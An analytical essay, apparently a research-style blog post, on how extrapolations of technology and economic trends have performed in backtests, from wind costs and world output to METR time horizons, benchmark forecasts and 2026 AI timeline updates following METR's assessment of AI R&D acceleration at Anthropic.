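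The fall in onshore wind costs is an example of a trend that sped up. A learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls when cumulative production doubles. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* put onshore wind's rate at 35% to 46% over the latest five years of data, two to four times the long-term figure. Most experts surveyed in 2015 had not expected costs to fall so fast, and an extrapolation at the old learning rate would also have underestimated the fall.

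### Did technology trends bend in 2008 or 2020?

Growth in supercomputer performance slowed around 2008 rather than speeding up. *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015) describes the TOP500 list, which has ranked the world's 500 largest supercomputers twice a year since 1993. From 1994 to 2008, the performance of the machine in 500th place grew by 90% a year. Over the following years it grew by about 55% a year, as eWeek reported in 2014. Extending the old rate from 2008 would have produced a forecast 2.8 times the actual performance after five years.

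The growth rate did not recover when the economy did, which is evidence against the recession as the cause. The combined performance of all 500 machines also stayed on its earlier trend until about June 2013, according to The Next Platform, and then its growth slowed. The totals in TOP500's *Highlights* (2014) imply growth of just 23% over the following year.

Erich Strohmaier, one of the list's editors, blamed the end of Dennard scaling. For decades, smaller transistors had needed proportionally less power, which let manufacturers make chips faster without overheating them, but eventually this stopped working. TOP500's website also pointed to a slowdown in Moore's law, but said there was no definitive cause. If Strohmaier is right, the slope change had little to do with the financial crisis, although the two coincided. Someone who looked only at the dates would have blamed the crisis and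 expected growth to rebound.

Solar prices rose for a while before 2009, mainly because materials had become more expensive. Nagy and colleagues fitted a trend line to all their data, which ran to 2009, so their forecast dropped sharply back to the line in its first year. This in effect treated the rise as a temporary shock, which industry experts also believed it was. A random walk with drift would have started from the higher price. Prices fell for years afterwards, so the trend line forecast them better this time. They rose slightly again in early 2021, when the cost of polysilicon shot up, as Quartz reported in *Is solar power getting cheaper*. *Clean technology cost projections*, a 2025 paper, still describes many forecasts for solar power and batteries as too pessimistic.

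### Jumps worth a century of progress

Faster learning in wind power changed the slope over several years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for more abrupt changes. It aimed to estimate how often a single development puts a technology decades ahead of its trend, to help judge whether AI might make such a jump.

The group measured each jump in years of earlier progress:

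jump = (new value − previous value) / (past progress per year) − years elapsed

If a measure had been rising by two units a year and went from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. For exponential trends, the same calculation uses logarithms. The group called a jump "large" if it was at least 100 years, and "robust" if it clearly departed from a well-established trend.

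| Development | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Eiffel Tower, 1889 | Tallest structure ever built | about 10,000 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |
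| Penicillin | US deaths from syphilis | none above 10 |

Across 38 trends, AI Impacts found 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress. Of these, 39 were large, and 14, which came from ten events, were both large and robust. Particle accelerators, telecommunications and chess program ratings showed no jumps of more than ten years.

Measuring a jump in years of past progress makes an improvement look larger when the earlier trend was slow. The Eiffel Tower counts as a larger jump than the first nuclear weapons, although it was less than twice as tall as the previous record holder and they were thousands of times as powerful per kilogram as ordinary explosives. A 10% improvement equals 95 years of progress if the past trend was 0.1% a year, but less than four months if it was 40% a year. At 40% a year, a 100-year jump would require an improvement of about 400 trillion times. So a field that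 is already moving fast could be transformed without a jump that counts as "large" by this measure.

The size of a jump also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, in which the growth rate itself rises.

These results are hard to reconcile with Farmer and Lafond's model. In their data, a technology that improved by 10% a year typically had yearly shocks of about 10%. An extra ten years of progress in a single year would then be a shock of roughly ten standard deviations, which a normal distribution practically rules out. The conflict arises partly because the two groups measured different things. AI Impacts mostly tracked record performances, often with long gaps between them, and a record can jump when someone builds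 one very large ship. The average cost of a widely used product tends to change more slowly.

The other part comes from how AI Impacts selected the trends. It looked for developments that seemed likely to have caused a jump, partly by asking people for suggestions, and then chose measures that might show it. AI Impacts (2019) acknowledged that it had no formal selection procedure and that the sample was probably heavily skewed towards large jumps. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had a large, robust jump at some point, and the group treats figures like this as a loose upper bound for similar trends. Even that bound is uncertain, because the group examined some trends for only short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

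Converting this into a yearly rate doesn't help much. The average trend had about 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, which implies a 1% chance over a decade. But some of the series go back thousands of years and have few reliable figures for the early years, and including those years makes jumps look rarer.

The growth rate after a jump can matter more to a forecaster than the jump itself. The aircraft speed record rose by 16 miles per hour a year before it jumped in 1956, and by 129 a year afterwards. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before 1987 and by 5.7 a year afterwards. In both cases, restarting the forecast from the latest value would have accounted for the jump, but a forecast that kept the old growth rate would soon have been far too low.

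### Twelve thousand years of world output

The largest change of slope on record is probably that of the world economy during the Industrial Revolution. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, asked whether earlier history gave any sign that such a change was possible. The paper models world output, y, from 10,000 BC to 2019, with a growth rate that depends on the size of the economy:

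growth rate = s·y^B + δ + random shock

If B is zero, growth is exponential apart from the shocks. If B is positive, a larger economy grows faster, perhaps because more people have more ideas and everyone can use them. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, so the main term rises by about 46% each time output doubles. Doublings then come ever faster, and output reaches infinity at a finite date. The median estimate of that date is 2047.

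Roodman does not expect infinite output, and points out that the model ignores physical limits. His backtest of the model is more useful. For each date from 1600 on, he fitted the model only to earlier figures and checked where actual output fell in the range of predictions. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), his less technical account, reports that output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the model's predictions from data up to 1700. Output was above the 90th percentile again in 1870 and 1913, even though the model's data by then included the early Industrial Revolution.

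If the model were right, only about 1% of tests with 14 dates, like this one, would produce three results in a row above the 90th percentile. So the Industrial Revolution was a rupture even relative to a model in which growth accelerates. Extrapolating steady growth from 1700 would have produced a larger error.

Since 1960 the errors have gone the other way, and the four latest figures, from 1990 on, were all low. A smooth path from actual output in 2019 to infinity in 2047 would need initial growth of about 6.5% a year, but the world economy had grown by an average of 3.7% a year since 2000. US income per person has grown at a fairly steady 1.7% a year since 1820, and assuming a constant growth rate has given better forecasts for recent decades.

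An older forecast of the same kind has already failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to 2,000 years of world population and predicted, half-jokingly, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Roodman knew about both this slowdown and the Industrial Revolution when he devised the output model, so the backtest involves some hindsight, although each fit used only earlier data.

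The ancient figures are also very uncertain. Roodman's figure of $1.6 billion for world output in 10,000 BC is an estimate of four million people multiplied by $400 each, a rough value for subsistence. Until about 1800, growth in the series is mostly growth in estimated population, on the assumption that living standards hardly changed. An ancient historian objects to economists' claims of this sort in Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015). If incomes in antiquity rose and fell substantially, the series leaves out the booms and slumps that a study of ruptures needs. The first two figures are also 5,000 years apart, so the series could miss a surge lasting several centuries.

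The choice of model affects what counts as a break, as it did for the *Great Eastern*. On Roodman's accelerating curve, the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like small fluctuations. The economist Robin Hanson instead described history as a series of exponential phases, each much faster than the last, and suggested that output would double in a matter of days in the next one. Commenters on Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* argued over whether growth had changed in episodes like these. Roodman replied that any B above zero still leads to infinity, even if it isn't the value of one that Garfinkel had focused on. *A note on historical economic growth*, a Cold Takes post, describes the data as a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

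Two revolutions in 12,000 years are far too few to establish how often growth speeds up abruptly. If the yearly chance of a revolution has always been the same, the chance of another before 2100 is about 1%. But in Roodman's model, an economic explosion by then is almost inevitable.

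## How have extrapolations of AI capability done in backtests?

The record of AI progress is much shorter than those for solar power and world output. Comparable measurements of language models go back only to 2019, and most backtests of AI forecasts cover less than two years. But several forecasts from early 2025 can now be checked against outcomes, and most were too low.

### The METR time horizon

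The best-known of these forecasts comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Most AI benchmarks have a maximum score, and the best models soon get close to it, so a trend in the scores can't continue for long. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) instead measures models by the length of the tasks they can do. A model's METR time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Models usually finish such tasks much faster than people do, so the time horizon measures difficulty rather than how long a model works.

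The original suite has 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a second or so and the longest more than a day of work. Skilled professionals made over 800 timed attempts, and a task's length t is the geometric mean of the successful times. METR ran each model about eight times on each task and then fitted

p(success) = σ(β·(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

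Here h is the METR time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%.

The METR time horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. A log-linear trend through the 12 frontier models of those years gives a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

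The level of these estimates is less certain than the trend. When METR tried some of its own programming work as tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, so timing different people could change every estimate several-fold. But if all the estimates are off by the same factor of two, the date at which the trend reaches a given task length moves by only one doubling time, or seven months.

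Kwa and colleagues first tried to estimate the trend without the shortest tasks, which limited them to models from 2023 onwards. The doubling time was about six months with data from 2023 to 2025 but about three months with models from 2024 alone, and they concluded that no extrapolation from so few models would be robust. They therefore wrote 66 very short tasks, which even GPT-2 could sometimes do, and extended the series back to 2019. The longer trend matched the 2023–25 trend to within the margin of error. This was a backtest in reverse, since it used later models to predict earlier ones, and it did not show whether the faster growth in 2024 would last.

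### One year later

METR first published the trend in March 2025. The newest model then was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February, which had a METR time horizon of about 50 minutes. The table extends each of the paper's trends 12 months from there.

| Data behind the trend | Doubling time | Forecast for February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All models since 2019 | 7 months | 2.7 hours |
| 2023–25, without the shortest tasks | 6 months | 3.3 hours |
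| 2024, all tasks | 143 days | 4.9 hours |
| 2024, without the shortest tasks | 3 months | 13.3 hours |

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a METR time horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The main forecast was less than a quarter of that estimate, and the only forecast inside the interval came from the trend that Kwa and colleagues had trusted least. Their caution was still reasonable, because a trend through a handful of models from one year could easily have been noise, and they did warn that growth might have sped up.

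METR had also changed the test in January 2026, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53, for a total of 228 (METR, 2026). METR scored both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months later, on the old and new suites. Between the two models, the METR time horizon rose from 56 to 289 minutes on the old suite and from 60 to 320 on the new one. A seven-month doubling time would have given 137 and 146 minutes. The outcome was about twice the forecast on either suite, so the change in tasks explains very little of the miss.

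The revision made a bigger difference to older models. The estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. From that model to Claude Opus 4.5, two years later, the time grew 34-fold on the old figures and 89-fold on the new ones. The revision also shortened the estimated doubling time, from 165 days to 131 for the trend since 2023 and from 109 days to 89 for the trend since 2024. As with revised GDP figures, a backtest that starts in 2024 and uses the new estimates gives the forecaster a steeper recent trend than anyone could have seen at the time.

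*METR Time Horizons*, a post on these revised figures, put the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months and predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, and would soon be using too much computing power on it to keep expanding it at that rate.

Progress showed no sign of slowing by spring 2026. In April, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) used the relationship between general capability scores and METR time horizons to forecast a time horizon of 16 hours for Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR's estimate, published in May, was above 16 hours, where METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements are unreliable. Donahue's forecast was clearly better than the 3.3 hours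 implied by the seven-month trend, but METR could not measure how close it was with its tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an updated test that METR released in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the test includes much longer tasks and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

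### Predicting benchmark scores

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran a more formal backtest on 38 language models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size and used an expanding window that added one group at a time, giving three test periods.

They began by asking which measure of a model best predicts its benchmark scores, using an S-shaped curve,

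score = σ(a·x + b)

where x is the measure. One candidate was PC-1, the weighted average of a model's other benchmark results that best captures the differences between models. Another was the Elo rating, which comes from a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. On a scale where a perfect score is 1, the RMSE was 0.068 for PC-1, 0.080 for Elo, 0.102 for the computing power used in training, and 0.146 for the release date.

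PC-1 and Elo had an unfair advantage in that test because they can't be known until a model exists. The second test, which was closer to real forecasting, predicted the scores of frontier models from training compute or release date, either directly or by first extrapolating PC-1 or Elo along a straight line.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
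| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

An error of 0.095 is 9.5 percentage points, which is fairly good, but some of the test periods lasted only two months. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that this provides little evidence about longer forecasts. They also compared the six methods only with each other, not with a naive benchmark such as "no change".

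They then forecast scores on three harder benchmarks about a year ahead, predicting Elo from release date and scores from Elo. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real software bugs, Cybench consists of hacking challenges, and RE-Bench consists of machine-learning research tasks. Where they could, they made two forecasts for January 2026. The lower one assumed a simple agent program around the model, and the higher one assumed the best program anyone had built.

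The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were 54% and 87%. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, and a deliberately minimal agent scored about 74% with the same model. The higher forecast was about 6 points above Anthropic's result, and the lower one was about 20 points below the minimal agent's. The Cybench forecasts of 55% and 66% were both too low, since Anthropic reported 82% for Claude Opus 4.5. The RE-Bench forecast, an average score of 0.73 where 1 is the level of a human expert, is harder to check because METR's later work mostly converts RE-Bench results into passes and failures.

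Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecasts to be too low if reasoning models became dominant, because nearly all their data came from earlier models. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They probably also explain why the simple agent did so much better than forecast, since they could plan and check their work without an elaborate program to make them do so.

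They expected the best agents to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Anthropic reported a score above 90% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Their interval for reaching expert level on RE-Bench ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so almost any outcome would have been consistent with it.

### Eight curves and four measures

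The switch to reasoning models looks like an upward rupture. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tested which kind of curve works best across that switch. It used four measures of capability, including the logarithm of the METR time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale.

The ECI treats benchmarks rather like exam questions of varying difficulty. The expected score of a model with ability θ on a benchmark with difficulty b is

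σ(a·(θ − b))

where a measures how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. If a is 0.2, a model 5 points above the difficulty should score 73%, and one 10 points above should score 88%. Epoch AI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through others that overlap with both, which lets the scale run from GPT-3.5 in 2022 to the latest models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

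The spacing of these points depends on the equation, since ability has no natural unit. A straight line on the ECI could become a curve on another reasonable scale that ranks the models in the same order. New results can also change the estimates for old models, so a backtest on today's ECI doesn't use the estimates available at the time.

The other two measures were an index of mathematics benchmarks and one built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. Three were a straight line, a line that could bend once, and a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The other five accelerate, ranging from a curve only slightly steeper than a line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, as in Roodman's model of world output.

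Epoch AI fitted the curves to data up to a cutoff date and scored their predictions for the next six months, a horizon it had chosen in advance. It then repeated the test with later cutoffs, adding the newer data each time. The first cutoff was between January 2024 and January 2025, depending on the measure. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, one of which corrected for how more frequent releases can look like faster progress.

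The two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, did best on the ECI, the METR time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models, so the trend's level and slope changed at the same time. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

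A single straight line did best on WeirdML. The benchmark allows models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies had not trained their models for such conditions. Mathematics and programming are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before the change, so the test could have missed an acceleration.

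The winning curve did well partly because of hindsight. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, after the first cutoffs for the ECI and the METR time horizon, so a forecaster at those dates could not have fitted a second line or known that one would be needed. Perron's test of US output had the same weakness. The six-month test periods also overlap heavily and contain only one such change, so they are closer to a single rupture than to many independent trials. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found a further acceleration at Anthropic from October 2025, but the test periods include at most its first six months or so.

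The result is more useful as evidence about how to correct an extrapolation after a trend breaks. Once a few reasoning models existed, a new trend line fitted to them predicted the next six months better than one that averaged them with earlier models.

### Will growth level off?

Exponential growth can't continue forever, and many technologies follow a logistic curve, which starts out exponential and flattens towards a ceiling. The early part is very hard to tell from an exponential. If the METR time horizon h follows a logistic curve with ceiling γ, it is below the original exponential by the fraction h/γ. The gap is 10% at a tenth of the ceiling and 50% at half the ceiling, where growth starts to slow in absolute terms. In a list of the original paper's limitations published by METR, one of the paper's main authors puts the usual error on a single model's estimate at about a factor of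 two in each direction. A curve could therefore be halfway to its ceiling before any one model looked clearly out of line. Errors are similar across models, so several models in a row would show the slowdown sooner.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that levelling off is as plausible as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's data on 15 frontier models and estimated its halfway point as 6 June 2025. The best models then had a time horizon of around 100 minutes on METR's old tasks, which implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes.

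The newest model in Ge and colleagues' data came out on 19 November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, released within a week, was estimated at 289 minutes on the same tasks, and even the low end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was five hours. The simple logistic curve therefore failed almost at once, although it had fitted the past far better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. That comparison favoured the logistic curve, which has an extra parameter. It also measured errors in minutes, so a 10% error on the newest model in the data, at 173 minutes, counted about ten times as much as a 100% error on the first GPT-4, at 5.4 minutes. METR had fitted its exponential to logarithms, which give every doubling the same weight.

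Ge and colleagues say they intended the curve to show how fragile the exponential ones are, not to serve as a forecast. Their other model treats capability as the product of two technologies, basic language models and reasoning, each with its own logistic curve. One levels off as the other speeds up, and the product looks exponential as long as new technologies keep arriving. They estimated that reasoning would pass its halfway point in June 2026. The continued exponential growth that METR reported in November is evidence against an early plateau, but a defender of the model could say that another technology had arrived by then, so the model is hard to refute unless someone specifies in advance what counts as a new technology.

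METR rejects logistic fits because it has seen no slowdown. When the data cover only the part of the curve before growth slows, small differences in them can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's results, found a similar problem with curves that accelerate. It modelled each task's difficulty separately and tried four paths for the growth of ability, which all fitted about equally well. The table shows the average date at which each path reaches a METR time horizon of one working month and of 125 years.

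| Path | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

A commenter defending METR's approach pointed out that the reanalysis had left out the oldest models, and expected an exponential or slightly faster curve to fit best over the whole period. When the reanalysis was rerun with all the data, the four paths still fitted about equally well.

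This doesn't contradict Epoch AI's result, because the two tests measure different things. The reanalysis used leave-one-out scores, which measure how well a curve predicts each result from all the others, including later ones. A curve can do well on this measure and still forecast badly. The reanalysis also didn't test a line with a break at the first reasoning models, the kind of curve that did best in Epoch AI's comparison.

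### Tests that run out of hard tasks

All these comparisons get weaker as models approach the top of a test. The Decoder reported that only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. If a model's true success rate on such tasks is 50%, the rate measured on five tasks has a standard error of 22 percentage points, and one more success raises it by 20 points. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate on the old suite and 2.3 times on the new one, which has more long tasks.

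The worst consequence for a backtest is that forecasts above the limit can't be proved wrong. Forecasts of 20 hours and 200 hours for Claude Mythos Preview would both have been consistent with METR's reading. Benchmarks with a maximum score have a related defect, because forecasts of 95% and 99% differ by only four points even though the first implies five times as many failures.

Adding harder tasks solves this problem but creates others. People had completed and timed only five of the 31 tasks in the revised suite that take eight hours or more, and METR estimated how long the rest would take. If it systematically misjudged the length of the long tasks, part of the acceleration in 2025 could be measurement error, a concern the METR author attributes to a colleague. The author also says that METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly writes tasks that models can't yet do but might manage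 in a year or two, so the choice of tasks depends partly on the developers' expectations of progress.

Trends can differ a lot between tasks, even over the same period. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, half the 143 days they found for 2024 models on their own tasks. They suspected that the benchmark's annotators had underestimated how long the easy bugs take to fix, which would make the weaker models look worse than they were.

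The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks without assuming that it rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Frontier models crossed that range between 2023 and late 2024. Some of the rapid growth of 2024 may therefore have come from the unevenness of the scale, in which case the success of the three-month trend was partly luck. However, the rise from one hour to twelve lies outside the 2-to-30-minute range.

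METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at fields beyond software, including self-driving and visual computer use. It found similar exponential growth but very different levels, with time horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks we can learn almost nothing about economic change from the measure, because the tasks are contrived and the human times come from a small and biased sample. That seems too strong as an objection to the trend, since a constant bias would leave the doubling time unchanged, but it is a serious objection to taking the hours literally.

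Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a similar case with data from inside AI companies, and argues that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly exaggerate the length of real research tasks that AI can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough check. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

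Fitting METR's success curve to the middle of each range gives a task length for 50% success of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. Both are far below the 16 hours or more that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, but the increase implies a doubling time of about five months, faster than METR's original trend. The task length for 80% success rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. These 80% figures are extrapolations to tasks much shorter than those in the data, though they fit Naam's observation that progress at 80% reliability has been much slower than the forecasts.

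## Do the lessons of 2008 and 2020 apply to AI timelines?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Most timelines extend the trend of the last few years, so a rupture can make them wrong, as the financial crisis and the pandemic did to the economic output forecasts of 2007 and 2019. In November 2026 several well-known forecasters shortened their timelines by a year or more, largely because of a single report about one company.

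### A break inside Anthropic

From mid-August to late October 2026, METR staff studied internal data at Anthropic and interviewed its researchers. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Its main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws mostly on internal benchmarks. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

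According to hugobowne's notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic detects acceleration by fitting one straight line to the scores before a chosen model and another to the scores after it, then dividing the second slope by the first. The ratio depends on which model the analyst chooses. Choosing it after seeing the scores tends to exaggerate the change in slope, a problem that also affected Perron's tests of US output.

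Anthropic had earlier reported a ratio of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. With released models alone, the same year could be read as a level shift, with a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by growth at the old rate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that this was a reasonable reading until the unreleased models were added. With those models included, the data point to a slope change.

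METR's overall judgement was less precise than the 1.9 figure. It thought Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

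Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's researchers also disagreed about how to interpret what they saw. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details would help other companies go faster.

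Progress may also be slower on messier work than on the tasks in the index, which a computer or a language model can grade. The comparison period before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and if Anthropic's normal rate of progress were 25% higher than the rate measured then, the ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.5. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. Naam also cites an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This is compatible with METR's finding on training compute, because spending also covers experiments and staff.

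METR gave little weight to employees' estimates of their own productivity. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Even if that were true of some tasks, it would not make the whole company 12 times faster. A researcher who does half of the job 12 times faster and the other half at the old speed finishes the whole job only 1.8 times faster.

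METR's Kwa (2026) had used a different method in July, starting from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, but others at METR disagreed.

### Later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, considered 2027 the most likely year at the time, but his median estimate had already slipped to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

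The group's timelines then got longer. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had. A large part of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. The timelines have been getting shorter since. The table gives two of the forecasters' median dates for an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

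| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| About three months later | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the first of these moves mainly to METR's revised tasks and to new models that stayed on the faster trend. Kokotajlo also lowered the required METR time horizon at 80% reliability from three years to one year. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months, though it reflects a new view of the target rather than faster progress.

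In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a forecast based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assumed that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If uplift is now u, has to reach U, and its excess over one doubles every D months, the wait is

D · log₂[(U − 1)/(u − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were u = 2, D = 5 and U = 20, which give 21 months, or May 2028. The result is sensitive to the current uplift, which is hard to measure. An uplift of 1.2 would give 33 months, and the uplift of 4 that Anthropic's staff reported in April would give 13 months.

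By then, the group had three ways of estimating when the Automated Coder would arrive, based on the METR time horizon, uplift and revenue. All three gave similar dates, which the group took as a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness. But all three methods set the same threshold in the same model, so they shared its assumptions about how much AI would speed up research.

Those assumptions failed within three months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's report to estimate that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. Crediting AI with 80% of the extra 0.9 gives roughly the same figure. Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at under 4%.

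The surprise may have been smaller than that, because 1.7 is uncertain. Applying the same 80% share to METR's broader range of 1.3 to 3 gives about 1.2 to 2.6.

All the forecasters in the November update now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo previously gave a 50% chance of this before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

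| Method used in November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in coding uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in staff-reported uplift | mid-2028 |
| August model, filtered to match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

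Research taste is the ability to choose promising ideas and experiments. The two dates in the first row depend on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its parameters. The two in the second row depend on whether staff reports of past uplift are accurate or whether AI gave no meaningful help until a year ago. None of the first four methods allows for AI further speeding up its own improvement. A model that does would normally give earlier dates.

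The filtered model does allow for it. The August model produces many simulated futures, with different values for uncertain quantities. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations in which AI's contribution to the pace of progress matched METR's estimate. The median date among the remaining simulations was February 2027. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower growth than was typical in the first set.

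Filtering is a sound way to update a model if the model is basically right and the new figure is accurate. Here, the surviving simulations came from the extreme end of a model that had just made a large error, and Lifland and colleagues could not say with confidence why it had been wrong. The figures for May and November also fit more than one curve. The speedup's excess over one rose from 0.2 to 0.7. If that excess keeps growing by the same factor, the speedup reaches about 3.5 by May 2027, but it reaches only 2.2 if the excess keeps growing by the same amount.

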